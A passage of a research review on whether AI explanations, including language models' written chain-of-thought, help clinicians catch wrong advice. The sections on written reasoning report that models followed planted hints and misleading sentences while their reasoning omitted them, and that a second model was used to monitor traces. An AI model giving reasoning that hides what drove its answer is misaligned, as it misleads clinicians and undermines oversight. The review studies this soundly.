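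The conflict did not trouble the clinicians much, provided the alert was right. A senior doctor said there were many cases in which different evidence led to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if "the explanation's not that great", because staff would still have to work out what was wrong. This is reasonable for an alert that only prompts staff to check on the patient, but would be less so for advice to start a drug.

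Twelve of the 14 said that agreement with their own thinking affected their trust. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". In machine learning, ground truth means the verified answers used to score a model, but here it meant what the doctor already believed. The doctors in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* also judged explanations by whether they matched their own beliefs, which favours explanations that seem plausible over those that accurately report what the model did. The Australian study can't show the effects of judging explanations this way, because every alert in it was correct.

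People may not notice when explanations conflict. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which many participants missed that two explanations prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

### Written reasoning from language models

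Language models can explain themselves in sentences, which need no training to read. Unlike a SHAP chart, reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, because the model generates text a word or so at a time and each new word depends on the text so far. But most of the computation takes place in numbers that never become words, so the written steps may have little to do with the answer.

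In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what faithful reasoning requires. The answer must depend on each step, so that changing a step could change the answer, and the steps must include every critical cause. The authors also ask for sound logic, though they accept that an explanation can accurately describe bad reasoning.

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method it described works, but the description left out part of what the model had done.

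To test whether a model's explanation reports what it did, researchers usually ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six types of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favours the answer and hidden data that look like an answer key. In experiments from 2025 that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

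#### Medical tests

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When a hint pointing to a wrong option was added, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, but Claude still chose the wrong option 80% of the time.

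Afolabi and colleagues also ran a deletion test. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question, then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers take this as likely evidence that the models often came up with their reasons after choosing an answer.

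That evidence is weaker than it looks. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A doctor who used all four clues might well reach the same diagnosis with one of them blacked out. The paper also concludes that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but this compares the share of wrong answers that deletions corrected with the share of right answers they spoiled. GPT-5 got only eight questions wrong, so its share of corrected answers is based on just those eight, and the average accuracy of all three models fell slightly when passages were missing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the study the closest attempt to fill this gap in medicine, but notes that it is small and relies on multiple-choice questions.

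A misleading sentence is more dangerous when the doctor hasn't seen it than when she typed it herself. For example, staff may copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it reads like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, come closer to this case. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, which either gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option or just asserted that the option was correct. GPT-5.4, the strongest of their three models, chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented evidence and 49% of the time after the bare assertion.

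They then checked 1,153 of the questions to see where the models' text mentioned the misleading sentence. Many models now write a long reasoning trace before a shorter response. The traces, which were available for two of the three models, did not mention the sentence 2% to 19% of the time. The responses of all three models did not mention it 10% to 93% of the time. Clinicians usually see only the response, because the companies that make the leading models withhold the full trace.

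A response that doesn't mention a misleading sentence may or may not be safe. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 61% of the responses that left out a bare assertion, but in only 2% of those that left out invented evidence, where it mostly kept to another answer. A doctor who doesn't know what is in the record can't tell which kind of sentence the response left out.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also gave the text to a second AI model and asked it to identify answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. Using the traces of one open model, it caught 78% of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Using the responses, it never caught more than 32%. The 78% figure is probably too high, since the researchers wrote the second model's instructions after studying the same data. With general instructions it caught 46%, still well above the highest rate from responses.

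#### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If a hint favours pneumonia, for example, the model might write about the patient's fever and cough and conclude that the patient has pneumonia. Those steps may have produced the answer, but they don't explain why the model wrote about the fever and not about the swollen leg that suggests a clot.

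*Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to test this by cutting the reasoning off at different points and having the model finish it repeatedly. Linzmayer and Elhadad applied this method to 40 traces in which a small model had followed a misleading sentence without mentioning it. They attached the first part of each trace to the same question with the misleading sentence removed. When that sentence had contained invented evidence, the model typically reached a 50% chance of giving the wrong answer after about a third of the trace. When it had been a bare assertion, this took about 72% of the trace. The written steps therefore carried the sentence's influence without mentioning it, which partly supports the objection. By Barez's criteria, such reasoning affects the answer but is incomplete, and it omits what a doctor would need to find the mistake in the notes.

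A correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. On 150 medical exam questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. This may be because a model can answer an easy question from memorised patterns, so the steps it writes don't affect the answer. Barez and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks, where the model needs it to reach the answer.

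#### Why readers take reasoning for understanding

Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as a report of what the model computed. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, then checked the papers in high-stakes fields by hand. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 contained claims that would fail if the written reasoning did not match the model's computation.

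Lack and colleagues argue that the form of the text encourages this. Phrases about weighing evidence and revising an assumption sound like a person thinking, so readers picture a reasoner behind them. Readers defer to that reasoner only if they also believe it knows more than they do, and years of headlines about AI outperforming doctors have encouraged that belief. They may then extend that belief to other tasks, trusting a model's diagnoses in general because it is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans.

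They conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. Their paper is an argument with no new experiment, and this advice goes further than the evidence. A model's written reasons contain specific claims, such as that the patient's potassium was 6.1 yesterday, and a doctor can check those claims against the record whether or not they led to the model's answer. Barez and colleagues would keep written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but would not call it an explanation of the model until somebody has tested whether it matches what the model did.

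### How much fidelity each purpose needs

How accurately and completely an explanation must reflect what the model did depends on what the clinician needs it for. A partial explanation can be enough when she can check what it includes, but not when she needs to rule out that the model relied on a particular factor.

| Purpose | What the explanation must get right | What would meet the need |
|---|---|---|
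| Sending someone to the bedside | Very little, because staff will examine the patient anyway | A short list of abnormal readings |
| Finding a faulty input behind an alert | Whether the output depended on that input | Running the model again without it |
| Auditing a model for shortcuts | The main influences, across many patients | Several methods that have passed randomisation and deletion tests on that model |
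| Telling a patient why he lost priority | Every factor that carried weight | A readable model |
| Checking a chatbot's argument | Whether each claim is true of this patient | The record and the patient, with the reasoning treated as a draft |
| Choosing a treatment | How the treatment affects patients, which a faithful account of the model cannot establish | Clinical trials |

Test results apply to the particular combination of explanation method and model that was tested. In Chapagai's study, Grad-CAM produced focused maps for the convolutional network but spread its highlighting almost evenly over the image for the transformer. A supplier could replace a convolutional network with a transformer and keep the same heat map display, and the radiologist would have no indication that the maps had become much less informative. Hospitals should therefore ask for fidelity tests on the model they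 are buying, and for new tests whenever the supplier changes it.

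## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Even a perfectly faithful explanation protects a patient only if it leads a doctor to reject wrong advice they would otherwise have followed. Fidelity tests can't measure this because they don't involve doctors making decisions. To measure it, researchers have to give clinicians a set of cases in which some of the AI's advice is wrong, then compare clinicians who see explanations with those who see only the advice.

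### How far wrong advice misleads clinicians

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice that comes without explanations. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for signs of cancer, and showed them a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy ranged from only 20% for the least experienced to 46% for the most experienced.

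These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. Correct suggestions probably raised the 80%, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The harm is still hard to dismiss, and it also occurs outside radiology. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

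AI can mislead doctors when it is wrong and still help patients overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. The evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies, so Sánchez treats it as a warning that needs confirming. The review also describes a trial in which doctors made too little use of good advice. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

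Experiments have mostly found that explanations help by making doctors accept more of the AI's correct advice. Supporters usually promise that explanations will make doctors reject more wrong advice, because hospitals count on clinicians to catch errors.

### Biased advice with and without a heat map

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked them to judge whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary model for some cases and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians saw only the predictions. The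 rest also saw a heat map, which could have revealed the bias by highlighting something irrelevant on the X-ray.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. With AI, it was:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76% | 77% |
| Biased model | 62% | 64% |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown without explanations and by 9.1 points when shown with heat maps explaining them, so clinicians who saw the heat maps did slightly better. People sometimes cite only the 9.1-point figure, which makes it sound as if the explanations caused the fall.

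The difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even a gain of 7.2 would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) write in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* that standard explanations did not prevent the harm, which is a fair summary.

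This result is about heat maps, and another kind of explanation might have done better. A doctor who saw "age 87" at the top of a list of reasons for pneumonia would have had a much clearer clue than a bright patch on an X-ray, much as "priest's visit" would have been a clear clue in the model that predicted deaths. But Nagendran's group describe one test outside imaging in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice about psychiatric drugs.

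### Sepsis doses with no agreed answer

In an experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases from a set of 24. For some cases they had no help. For others they saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the doses an AI system recommended, or the AI's doses with a list of the inputs that had most influenced them.

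Doctors who saw the AI's recommended doses prescribed quite differently from doctors who had no help, but adding an explanation did not increase the AI's influence. The average difference in fluid was 90 millilitres an hour with the recommendation alone and 85 with the explanation added. The difference in vasopressor dose was the same with or without the explanation.

This result leaves open whether explanations help doctors catch errors, because the experiment measured how much explanations persuade doctors, not whether they do so in the right cases. Doctors disagree widely about how to treat low blood pressure in sepsis, and nobody could say which of the AI's doses were wrong. If the explanations had led doctors to follow good recommendations more closely and bad ones less closely, the two changes could have cancelled out in the average, and the experiment would have recorded no effect.

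Nagendran's group suggest several reasons for the result. Doctors who were open to changing their minds may already have done so on seeing the doses alone. Doctors making 16 demanding decisions in a row may also have settled early on a habit of using or ignoring the explanation. Several doctors commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense to them.

The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. This is a reason to be careful with studies that ask clinicians for their opinions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten British radiologists used a simulated AI system to help judge how far lung cancers had spread. They said that all three types of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system, and that explanations helped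 them confirm or challenge its advice. They may well be right, but the study did not measure how often they challenged wrong advice.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable large experiment used written reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists and gave each of them 20 published cases with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others had help from GPT-4, by now an old model, in one of three forms:

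- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of possible diagnoses, here five of them with a short justification for each
- a diagnosis with a chain-of-thought explanation

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists without AI, or about two and a half more correct diagnoses over 20 cases, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis, or about one and a half more. The list of five gave no significant benefit over working without AI.

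The figures Spitzer's group report on who followed which advice don't support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

| GPT-4's output | Followed with bare diagnosis | Followed with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 30.4% |

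Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations just as often whether or not they could read the explanations. They followed right diagnoses more often when they could read them, but the increase came mostly from cases where the explanation was faulty. If they had been checking the reasoning, a faulty explanation should have made them more suspicious. Lack and colleagues cite research in which people gave more trust when there was an explanation, even though its content was random, and something similar may have happened here. The cases with faulty explanations may also have been easier to diagnose.

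Showing the reasoning seems to work better than showing the list of five options. Radiologists who saw the list accepted GPT-4's first choice in 80% of the cases where both that choice and its justification were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so readers stop thinking of others. Miller's evaluative AI could have the same problem because it also presents several options, although this list differed by ranking them and giving no evidence against any.

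The gain of 7.2 points is hard to interpret, partly because the groups received different advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Following that one extra right answer can raise a radiologist's score by up to 5 points, which could account for much of the gain.

Spitzer's group tried to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice's quality. After they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, accuracy was still higher with the reasoning. When they kept only the cases in which all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, but the explanations had no significant effect. They reasonably note that this comparison excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. Accuracy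 that high also suggests that GPT-4 was right in nearly all the remaining cases, so the comparison provides little evidence about wrong advice.

The experiment was also small, with 23 radiologists in the reasoning group and 24 in the bare diagnosis group. Adjusting for differences in experience and other characteristics left the reasoning group with a 7.0-point advantage that was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 was wrong in four of the cases it reasoned through, so all the experiment's evidence on how reasoning affects radiologists' responses to wrong advice comes from 23 people looking at the same four patients.

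### Good advice that doctors ignore

The strongest evidence for visual explanations comes from brain scans. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read all the scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and marks on the scan. Because each participant was compared only with themselves, differences in skill between groups could not distort the result, as they might have in Spitzer's experiment.

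The marks made participants less likely to reject correct advice. They also improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. Gaube's group found that rejecting correct advice did more damage overall than accepting incorrect advice.

*The Lancet Digital Health* published what appears to be the same trial in October 2026. According to a summary on a medical blog, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), the trial included 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised readers, and the AI was right for 80% of the scans. Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A reader who is right 75% of the time without help would then be right about 85% of the time.

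The 1.84 figure compares marked advice with no AI at all. Correct predictions without marks would also have improved accuracy, so the figure doesn't show how much the marks added. It also covers only correct advice, so a reader could achieve the same improvement by accepting everything the AI said.

The finding that distrust does more damage than trust depends partly on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right about 40 of 50 scans, a doctor who rejects a fifth of the correct predictions makes eight errors. If she also accepts half of the ten wrong predictions, she makes five more. Distrust causes more of her errors, even though she is far more likely to accept a wrong prediction than to reject a correct one. If the AI were right about only 25 scans, the same habits would lead to five errors from distrust and 12 or 13 from trust. The balance also depends on how much harm each error does,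 since sending home a patient with a bleed is usually worse than ordering a second scan for a patient without one.

*Calibrating Reliance* also found that doctors often ignore good advice. It reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI scans and electrocardiograms. As in cognitive forcing, participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The AI's advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first may protect them from the AI's mistakes but also make them slower to correct their own.

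### Explanations that help some readers more than others

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. About 220 physicians, most of them radiologists, saw either a local explanation, which marked the relevant area of the X-ray, or a global one, which compared the X-ray with examples of the diagnosis from other patients. When the AI was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%.

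The marked area made physicians more willing to accept the AI's diagnosis but no better at recognizing when it was wrong. Every physician saw one of the two kinds of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than none. But when the AI was wrong, about three-quarters of the physicians' diagnoses were wrong too, so neither kind was much of a safeguard.

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports on research led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which tested several kinds of explanation for skin disease diagnosis on clinicians and the public. The benefits and risks varied with the user's expertise. Clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without any explanation, and people relied on the AI more when the explanation came before they had formed a view.

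Explanations can affect people with the same job differently. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. When they also saw an explanation, some did worse than with the estimate alone, so a hospital would need to look at individual results as well as the average to find out which staff the explanations had made worse. The explanations increased the sonographers' confidence but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model.

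### Accuracy without better discernment

In several of these experiments, explanations made people agree with the AI more often. When the AI is usually right, agreeing more often is enough to improve accuracy. A study from outside medicine shows how this works by reporting decisions about right and wrong advice separately.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 members of the public, recruited online, judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high. The researchers required some experience of buying or assessing used cars and excluded professional dealers, and none of the participants took part as a clinician. Each participant assessed 16 cars with AI advice that was right for three-quarters of them, and half of the participants also read a written explanation.

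With explanations, participants accepted right advice about 75% of the time instead of 70%. They rejected wrong advice about 38% of the time instead of 40%. The number of appropriate decisions in 100 cases is

right advice × share accepted + wrong advice × share rejected

Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people accept 56 of the 80 right recommendations and reject 8 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 64 appropriate decisions. With explanations, they accept 60 of the right recommendations and reject 7.6 of the wrong ones, which makes 67.6. If the same people used an AI that was right in only 20 cases, explanations would lower the total from 46 to 45.4.

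| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 80 of 100 cases | 64 | 67.6 |
| AI right in 20 of 100 cases | 46 | 45.4 |

At these rates, explanations raise the total whenever the AI is right in more than about 29% of cases. Almost any system a hospital would buy is right that often on average, but it might not be for every group of patients. Jabbour's biased model, for example, would have been wrong for most patients over 80 who did not have pneumonia, however well it did on other patients.

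Most of the gain of 3.6 decisions could occur even if explanations made nobody better at telling right advice from wrong. If explanations made everyone 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, people would accept 60 of the 80 right recommendations and reject 7 of the 20 wrong ones. That is a total of 67 correct decisions, 3 more than without explanations.

Discernment is the difference between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Without explanations, the car buyers accepted 70% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a difference of 10 points. With explanations, the difference improved slightly to 13 points. Mishra and colleagues found no significant evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, but they could not rule it out. Their data would fit a fall of about 8 points in the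 rejection of wrong advice or a rise of about 4.

Counting appropriate decisions also gives every mistake equal weight. In the example where the AI is right in 80 cases, explanations lead people to accept four more right recommendations and 0.4 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the harm cancels the benefit. That ratio may be plausible for insulin doses in intensive care, though it would be absurd for car prices. A nurse who rejects a good dose can correct the patient's blood sugar an hour later, but a large overdose can cause brain damage.

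Mishra's group also tested a display that showed what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, alongside its overall advice. People followed the overall advice more when the two conclusions agreed. However, the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Participants who saw the extra detail rejected wrong advice 36% of the time, compared with 42% for those who did not. When the two conclusions conflicted, people's behaviour did not change. Medical systems that combine scans with patient records could offer a similar display. In practice, agreement between the two conclusions would often be some evidence that the advice was right, but a doctor would need to know how strong that evidence was.

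### Why few experiments can settle the question

These experiments include few cases of wrong advice because researchers want the AI to be about as accurate as a real one. To detect whether an explanation raises the rejection of wrong advice from 40% to 50%, a study would need about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group, by the usual statistical standards. If each doctor sees 20 cases and the AI is wrong in four, that means nearly 100 doctors in each group. The real number would be higher because decisions by the same doctor or on the same case are not independent.

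Spitzer's experiment had 92 such decisions in the reasoning group and 120 in the bare diagnosis group. The experiment was large enough to detect a sizeable change in overall accuracy, but these were too few decisions to detect a moderate change in how often radiologists caught errors. Much of the literature has the same weakness. When a study finds no significant effect on the rejection of wrong advice, there may be no effect, or a modest benefit or harm that the study was too small to detect.

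Researchers could include more wrong advice in a study, as Jabbour's team did with its biased model. Doctors may notice that the system is unreliable and become more suspicious than they would be on a ward, where errors are rarer. They may also miss the problem, as most physicians in Vinas's experiments did. Either way, a rejection rate measured with frequent errors may not apply to a system that goes wrong once a week.

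Four experiments compared explanations when advice was good and when it was bad, and their outcomes differed.

| Experiment | Explanation, and what it was compared with | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat map, against prediction alone | 77% correct, against 76% | 64% correct, against 62% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning, against bare diagnosis | 91% to 94% followed, against 81% to 90% | About 30% followed in both groups |
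| Prinster and colleagues | Marked area, against examples from other patients | 93% correct, against 85% | 24% correct, against 26% |
| Mishra and colleagues (members of the public) | Written reasons, against advice alone | 75% accepted, against 70% | 38% rejected, against 40% |

In every row people did at least a little better with good advice. None of the experiments shows a clear change with bad advice.

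### What separates the favourable results

Studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The largest gains, Spitzer's 12.2 points and the odds of 1.84 for brain scans, are measured against having no AI, so most of the benefit may come from the prediction. When researchers compare explained advice with the same advice unexplained, the benefit usually shrinks or disappears. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

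Favourable results also tend to come from experiments in which the AI was right about 80% of the time and the researchers scored overall accuracy. In those conditions, an explanation that merely persuades doctors to follow the AI will look helpful. This is a real benefit if doctors were ignoring good advice, and Gaube's group make a good case that many do. But such a result is not evidence that a hospital's doctors will catch the AI's errors.

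The value of an explanation seems to depend more on whether it helps a clinician check the advice than on how much information it gives. Bjelogrlic and colleagues summarise research in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the advice easier than blindly accepting it. A mark on a brain scan shows a radiologist where to look, and she can then see whether there is blood. The list of inputs in Nagendran's experiment gave doctors no way to work out whether 90 millilitres an hour was too much. Reading a page of GPT-4's reasoning may take more effort than making the diagnosis.

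Being able to check the AI's advice isn't enough, because the physicians in Prinster's study could also look at the marked area and still followed most of the wrong advice. One reason may be that shadows on a chest X-ray are more ambiguous than fresh blood on a CT scan, so a doctor who looks at the marked area can persuade herself that she sees what the AI reported. Marks also can't help when the AI misses a bleed, just as missed sepsis cases triggered no alert, and the doctor may even find the unmarked scan reassuring.

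Specialists are better at recognising wrong advice, as Dratsch's results show, but they may also be quicker to dismiss advice that is right. Nagendran's group describe an earlier chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations improved the accuracy of doctors who were not specialists in the task. Novices in the brain scan experiment also found the marks especially useful. Less experienced readers have the most to gain from good advice, but they are also the least able to tell when a mark is in the wrong place. General training in AI doesn't solve this problem, since Sánchez reports that wrong advice still misled physicians who had received such training.

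One favourable result concerns learning rather than single decisions. Medical Xpress (2023) reports on an experiment in which radiologists outlined brain tumours by hand 690 times, with help from machine learning systems that performed well or badly. Radiologists who worked with a poor system got worse without explanations. With explanations, they did not adopt its errors, and some learned from its mistakes. An outline is easy to compare with the scan, so this fits the pattern of explanations helping where the reader can check them. The result also suggests a benefit that a test of 20 unrelated cases would miss, because a radiologist who sees how a system goes wrong may be readier for the same mistake later.

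## Whether clinicians can use explanations under bedside conditions

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, clinicians judged written cases or scans one at a time, with no patient in the room. A nurse watching twelve infusions amid constant alarms has far less attention to spare. Even an accurate explanation may not help her if she never looks at it, or if reading it takes longer than the decision allows.

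### What doctors look at

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) came closer to bedside conditions by using a hospital's simulation suite. Nineteen intensive care doctors, with between two months and 14 years of experience in the field, wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis. A mannequin with a vital signs monitor and a paper chart served as the patient, and an experimenter played the nurse. The doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A large screen beside the bed then showed an AI system's recommended doses, and the doctor could keep or change the original doses. Each patient took about five and a half minutes.

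The researchers had invented the AI's advice. For four patients the doses were safe, and for two they were dangerously high or low. Four explanations appeared at the same time as the doses:

- how much better the AI rated its recommendation than the alternatives
- how it expected a change of dose to affect the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five inputs that mattered most
- the three training cases that had most influenced it

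The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra looks were at the recommended doses. The doctors looked at the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference too small to rule out chance.

The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but the eye-tracking data provide no evidence that the explanations were the reason. Each doctor had already chosen doses and may simply have noticed that the AI's doses were far from her own.

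The doctors' opinions of the explanations poorly predicted their behaviour, as in the same group's 2023 prescribing experiment. They rated the explanations' overall usefulness at 3.2 out of 4, but their rating of each type had no correlation with how often they looked at it. They rated the training cases only 1.4, yet looked at them more than any other type relative to the space they occupied, about six times as much as expected by chance, compared with about three times for the list of inputs. Gaze doesn't measure usefulness, though, and the doctors may have looked at the training cases longer just because they contained more text to read.

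People usually blink less when they concentrate. The doctors blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, monitor and chart, but about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's advice and explanations. This suggests they concentrated less on the AI's output, though blinking is an indirect measure.

The experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. Doctors looked at the explanations 25% more often when the advice was unsafe, compared with 37% more often for the screen as a whole. The increase for explanations may have been real, but 19 doctors were too few to confirm it, and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this lack of statistical power. They also used identical explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so nothing in the explanations distinguished the dangerous dose from the safe one. Because every recommendation came with explanations,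 the experiment can't show how the doctors would have done without them.

The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, so a doctor would hardly need an explanation to reject them. The experiment didn't test doses that were only slightly too high for the patient, for which a doctor might need one.

Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment with people who were not clinicians, in which both good and poor explanations made advice more influential. Those participants apparently read the explanations without judging their quality. The intensive care doctors may not even have read the explanations, since they didn't clearly turn to them when the advice looked wrong.

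### What questionnaires leave out

The mismatch between ratings and attention matters because much of the research on XAI in medicine relies on what users say. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) covers 82 studies from a search in May 2024. Thirty-three of them assessed understanding, and 17 did so only by asking users whether they understood. Just two used questionnaires to test users' mental models of how the system worked.

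Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also separate understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one of the studies, experts found the charts easy to read and could pick out the major and minor factors, but did not understand how the model behaved. Similarly, a nurse might truthfully report that the insulin pump's chart was clear and still expect the pump to allow for a drug that nobody had recorded.

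Few of the studies examined whether clinicians could use an explanation in the time they had. Twelve measured speed and twenty measured mental effort, but only five of the twenty used the standard questionnaire for mental effort. Users in several studies brought up time pressure themselves, but only one study specifically examined how explanations would fit into their work.

Many of the studies were also small. Of the 41 that collected only numerical data, 21 had 16 or fewer participants. Most researchers wrote their own questions and hardly any reused questions from earlier work, so their results are difficult to compare. Most studies also tested a prototype on a single occasion, so they cannot show whether, over several months, clinicians get quicker at reading explanations or stop looking at them.

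The review excluded studies that, like Nagendran's, simulated the AI, so it may underestimate how often researchers observe behaviour in realistic settings. Its findings on questionnaires still apply to the systems that developers have built.

### Testing awareness by stopping the simulation

Human factors researchers can test situation awareness without relying on opinions, usually with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They stop a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays and ask factual questions at each of Endsley's three levels.

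Suppose the designers paused the insulin pump simulation at 14:15, when the pump had reached its usual maximum rate. To test perception, they could ask the nurse for the current rate, which is 4 millilitres an hour. To test comprehension, they could ask why the pump last raised the rate. The correct answer is that the patient's blood sugar had stayed above target. To test projection, they could ask what the pump would do if nobody responded by 14:25. The correct answer is that it would hold the rate and call the doctor. A nurse who knew the current rate but expected it to rise to 6 would have made an error of projection, not perception, so the designers would know which part of the display to improve.

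Staff can't blank the screens around a real patient, so the method can only be used in simulations. Its scores also depend partly on memory. A nurse who can find the pump's rate at a glance may not need to remember it, and under the distributed model of situation awareness, the display can hold that information for her. A low perception score may therefore matter less than a wrong prediction, which she can't correct by looking at the screen unless it shows what the pump will do next.

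Jabbour, Spitzer and Prinster's groups recorded clinicians' decisions in their experiments on wrong advice, but did not pause the task to test situation awareness by asking what clinicians knew about a changing patient. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also do not include situation awareness among the nearly 40 properties they define for classifying healthcare studies. This suggests that researchers have not commonly measured it, though some may have done so under another name.

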